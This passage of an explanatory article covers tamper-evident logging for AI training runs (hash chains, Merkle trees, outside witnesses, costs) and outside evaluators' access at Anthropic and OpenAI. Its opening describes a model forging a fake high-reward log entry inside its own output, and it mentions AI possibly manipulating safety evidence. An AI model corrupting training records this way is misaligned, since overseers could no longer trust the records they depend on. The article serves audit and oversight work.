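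A model could also corrupt a log without unauthorized access, because it writes much of the text being logged. If the software marks the end of each entry with a blank line, a rollout could contain a blank line followed by text that looks like another entry with a high reward. The software can prevent this by storing the length of each text before the text itself.

### Four things to check

A log can be intact but still incomplete or wrong, so an auditor has to check four properties separately. Each of these checks can miss problems.

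| Property | How an auditor can check it | What can get past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Entries are unchanged | Compare the log with a fingerprint that an outsider received earlier | A change made before the outsider received it |
| No entries are missing | Compare entries with each other and with the computing time used | A few entries that never reached the log |
| Each entry was true when written | Rerun the code or judge behind it | An error in something nobody can rerun, such as a live website |
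| Each output came from the recorded weights | Run that checkpoint over the output | Text from a neighboring checkpoint |

Cryptography gives strong guarantees only about changes.

### Hash chains

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint $h_i$ of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

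$$h_i = H(i,\ \text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

The example below uses the puzzle from step 90, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoint 89 proposed puzzle t90-17 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Rollout r90-311 solved t90-17, reward 1 | 7c1e | b042 |
| 3 | Update 90 used r90-311 | b042 | 59da |

Suppose an engineer changes the reward in entry 2 to 0. The entry's content then no longer matches its fingerprint, b042. If the engineer replaces that fingerprint too, entry 3 still lists the old one. The engineer can hide that mismatch by recalculating entry 3, but then the final fingerprint is no longer 59da.

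Anyone who controls the storage can recalculate the whole chain in this way, and the result will look valid. Only someone who already has a copy of 59da can tell that the chain has changed. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain of two entries, but someone with the copy can detect that the log was shortened.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that keeps such a chain for AI workflows. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, deleted, inserted or reordered entries, and the library detected every change, as expected from the mathematics. Nakrani acknowledges that the library alone can't detect a full recalculation of the chain and leaves the outside fingerprint to future work.

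### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking a single entry in a chain is awkward. In the storage example, with 1.02 million rollouts over 1,000 steps, an auditor would have to recompute about 930,000 later links to confirm one rollout from step 90 against the final fingerprint.

A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes the entries, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, is left. For four rollouts A, B, C and D:

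$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_A, h_B),\ H(h_C, h_D)\big)$$

To prove that C is in the log, the developer supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of $h_D$ and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with each of these in turn, and compares the result with the root. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of rollouts the tree can hold, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for all 1.02 million. The auditor doesn't see the other rollouts, which helps when they contain trade secrets or personal data.

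A consistency proof shows that a longer log contains every entry of a shorter one, in the same order. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root and the combined hash of the four new entries. An auditor who has the old root needs only that combined hash to check the new root. If someone had altered one of the first four entries, the result would not match the new root. For a log of 1.02 million rollouts, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

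The tree also lets a developer delete a text without hiding the deletion. If a rollout contains someone's medical details, the developer can erase it, keep its fingerprint, and add an entry with the reason for the deletion and the name of whoever approved it. An outsider could guess a short or predictable text and check the guess against the fingerprint. To prevent this, the software can mix a secret random number into each text before hashing it, and erase the number along with the text.

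These proofs are of little use unless the auditor can trust the root. The developer could rebuild the entire tree, or keep two trees and show them to different people. To help detect this, an outside organization, called a witness, receives the signed root after every step, checks that it is consistent with the previous one, and keeps it. Several witnesses can catch a developer with two trees by comparing the roots they received. The witness should receive each root promptly, since it can't detect changes made before the root arrives.

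Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed in the early 2010s, already works this way on a huge scale. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and public logs built on Merkle trees record the certificates that authorities issue. In 2015, Google used these logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

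Google could spot those certificates because it knew which ones it had requested. Nobody outside a developer knows which rollouts a training run should contain, so outsiders couldn't check a public training log in the same way. Chrome and Safari also reject new certificates that lack a log's signed promise to include them. A developer could apply a similar rule by setting its training software to refuse any rollout without a receipt from the log, which would make it harder to train on unrecorded data by accident.

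### What protection costs

Hashing and signing take very little compute compared with training. Nakrani measured about 39 microseconds to record each event and 12 to verify it, using a single processor core and a log of 100,000 events. At those rates, recording 1.02 million rollouts would take about 40 seconds and verifying them about 12. Longer texts take more time to hash. If one core hashes 500 MB per second, the roughly 146 GB of rollouts, proposals and judge records in the storage example would take about five minutes. The full training states would take about 62 hours, but a developer could split that work among many cores.

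Signatures add little computation or storage. The designers of Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, reported in 2011 that one four-core processor could make 109,000 signatures a second, enough to sign every rollout in about ten seconds. With a Merkle tree, the developer signs only one root per step. A witness would store 32 bytes for each root and 64 for its signature, or 96 KB for the whole run.

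Keeping the log separate from the training system takes far more effort. The log needs its own machines, administrators and signing key, and the training machines should be able to add entries but not change them. If the key is stored on a training machine, anyone who takes over that machine can sign anything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the effort. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company isolated risky workloads, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing access privileges. The paper reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research but gives no figure, and only a small part of the work concerned logs.

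Reading the records also takes more computing than protecting them. In OpenAI's monitoring, detectors check every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers.

The other large expense is independent custody, in which an outside organization holds full copies of the records. A second copy of the text would cost only about another $3 a month to store, but the custodian would also need staff, legal agreements and strong security, because a collection of rollouts from a leading model would attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

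An outside witness that holds only fingerprints of the records has little worth stealing, but it can't restore a rollout that the developer loses. A sensible policy would be to send the witness fingerprints for every run, and full copies only for the runs behind the most capable models.

### False entries

Signatures and hash chains don't show that an entry was accurate when it was recorded. If a bug labels rollouts from checkpoint 88 as coming from checkpoint 89, the developer can still sign the false entry, and the hash chain will preserve it.

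Some log entries record claims rather than measurements. Suppose a judge scores an answer 0.8 and writes that it rewarded the clear explanation. The log is good evidence that the judge wrote those words, but only rescoring the answer with a less clear explanation would show whether clarity raised the score. A proposer's stated reason for writing a puzzle and an engineer's stated reason for changing a setting need the same caution. The log should label each field by its source, so that nobody mistakes a model's explanation for a test result.

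### Missing entries

An entry that never reached the log leaves no broken link, so an auditor has to look for disagreements with other records. Some are easy to find, such as a prompt that lists puzzle t47-51 as an example when the log has no such puzzle. Groups also have a known size, so a missing attempt shows up in the count. Suppose five of eight attempts succeeded and the log gives the group's average reward as 0.625. If only seven attempts remain, four of them successful, the missing one must have scored $8 \times 0.625 - 4 = 1$.

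Someone could remove a whole group and every reference to it. If the group affected an update, recomputing that update might reveal the gap. If the software had discarded the group before training, the main remaining trace would be the computing time used to generate it.

An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so the 8.2 billion tokens in the storage example need about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$. If a GPU performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second during generation, the work takes about 360 GPU-hours. A bill for 500 GPU-hours would need explaining, although failed attempts and ordinary testing might account for the difference. The auditor could refine the estimate by timing a sample of the same work.

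This check catches only large omissions. With a margin of error of 5%, it could miss about 51,000 rollouts, or 50 full steps of training. The figures for computing time also have to come from someone who doesn't keep the log. A cloud company's bill would work, but a developer that owns its data centers may have no similar outside record.

Before August 2026, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every training run that used tools. An auditor who finds no alerts for such a run from that period can't conclude that nothing happened unless the log also shows that the monitor was on.

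### What Anthropic has built

The central records that Anthropic aims to have by January 2027 would put much of this evidence in one place. Under its scaling policy, the AI searching them will also look for training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. The public version of the goal does not mention fingerprints held outside the company. Without such fingerprints, they would help Anthropic investigate its own models but would give outsiders little protection against Anthropic changing the records.

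AI analysis can be unreliable. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind safety assessments, developers consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

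Anthropic has made more progress on linking outputs to weights. In October 2026, it reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic, the stream of text passing between its systems. A signature lets the receiving system detect whether anything altered the tokens on the way. The signing has caught one fault so far, which was extremely rare and harmless.

Signing doesn't establish which model produced the tokens, since a server running the wrong weights could sign its output too. Anthropic has therefore also built a prototype of what it calls "inference verification", which runs on its production systems and checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It has not published the prototype's error rate or said whether the prototype covers training rollouts, which would be harder to verify because the weights change at every update.

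### What outside evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside researchers work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic offered access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and talking to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this kind of access, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

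Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR has no access to the model's architecture, so it could probably read rollouts but not repeat a weight update independently.

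OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. An auditor would need all three to repeat an update. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes much tighter terms for Transluce's work. The table combines these terms with those reported by Reuters, ITPro and Mother Jones.

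| Evaluator | Agreed access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as for Anthropic's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
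| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, flagged behavior and records of interventions, over four months | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff it may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, over six weeks | OpenAI rules on further requests, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
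| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion about the program as a whole. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That could be a serious gap for an auditor, because a chat message may be the only record of why an engineer changed a run. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

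Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise with METR, but its choice of evaluators has drawn criticism. It named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although it pays for Accenture's work and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about those gaps. But its published terms include no way to check whether any transcripts are missing or altered. An evaluator who arrives in December can't tell whether someone rewrote a July log in September unless an outsider has held a fingerprint of it since July. Both companies could start sending out fingerprints while they negotiate everything else, because a properly made fingerprint reveals no trade secrets.
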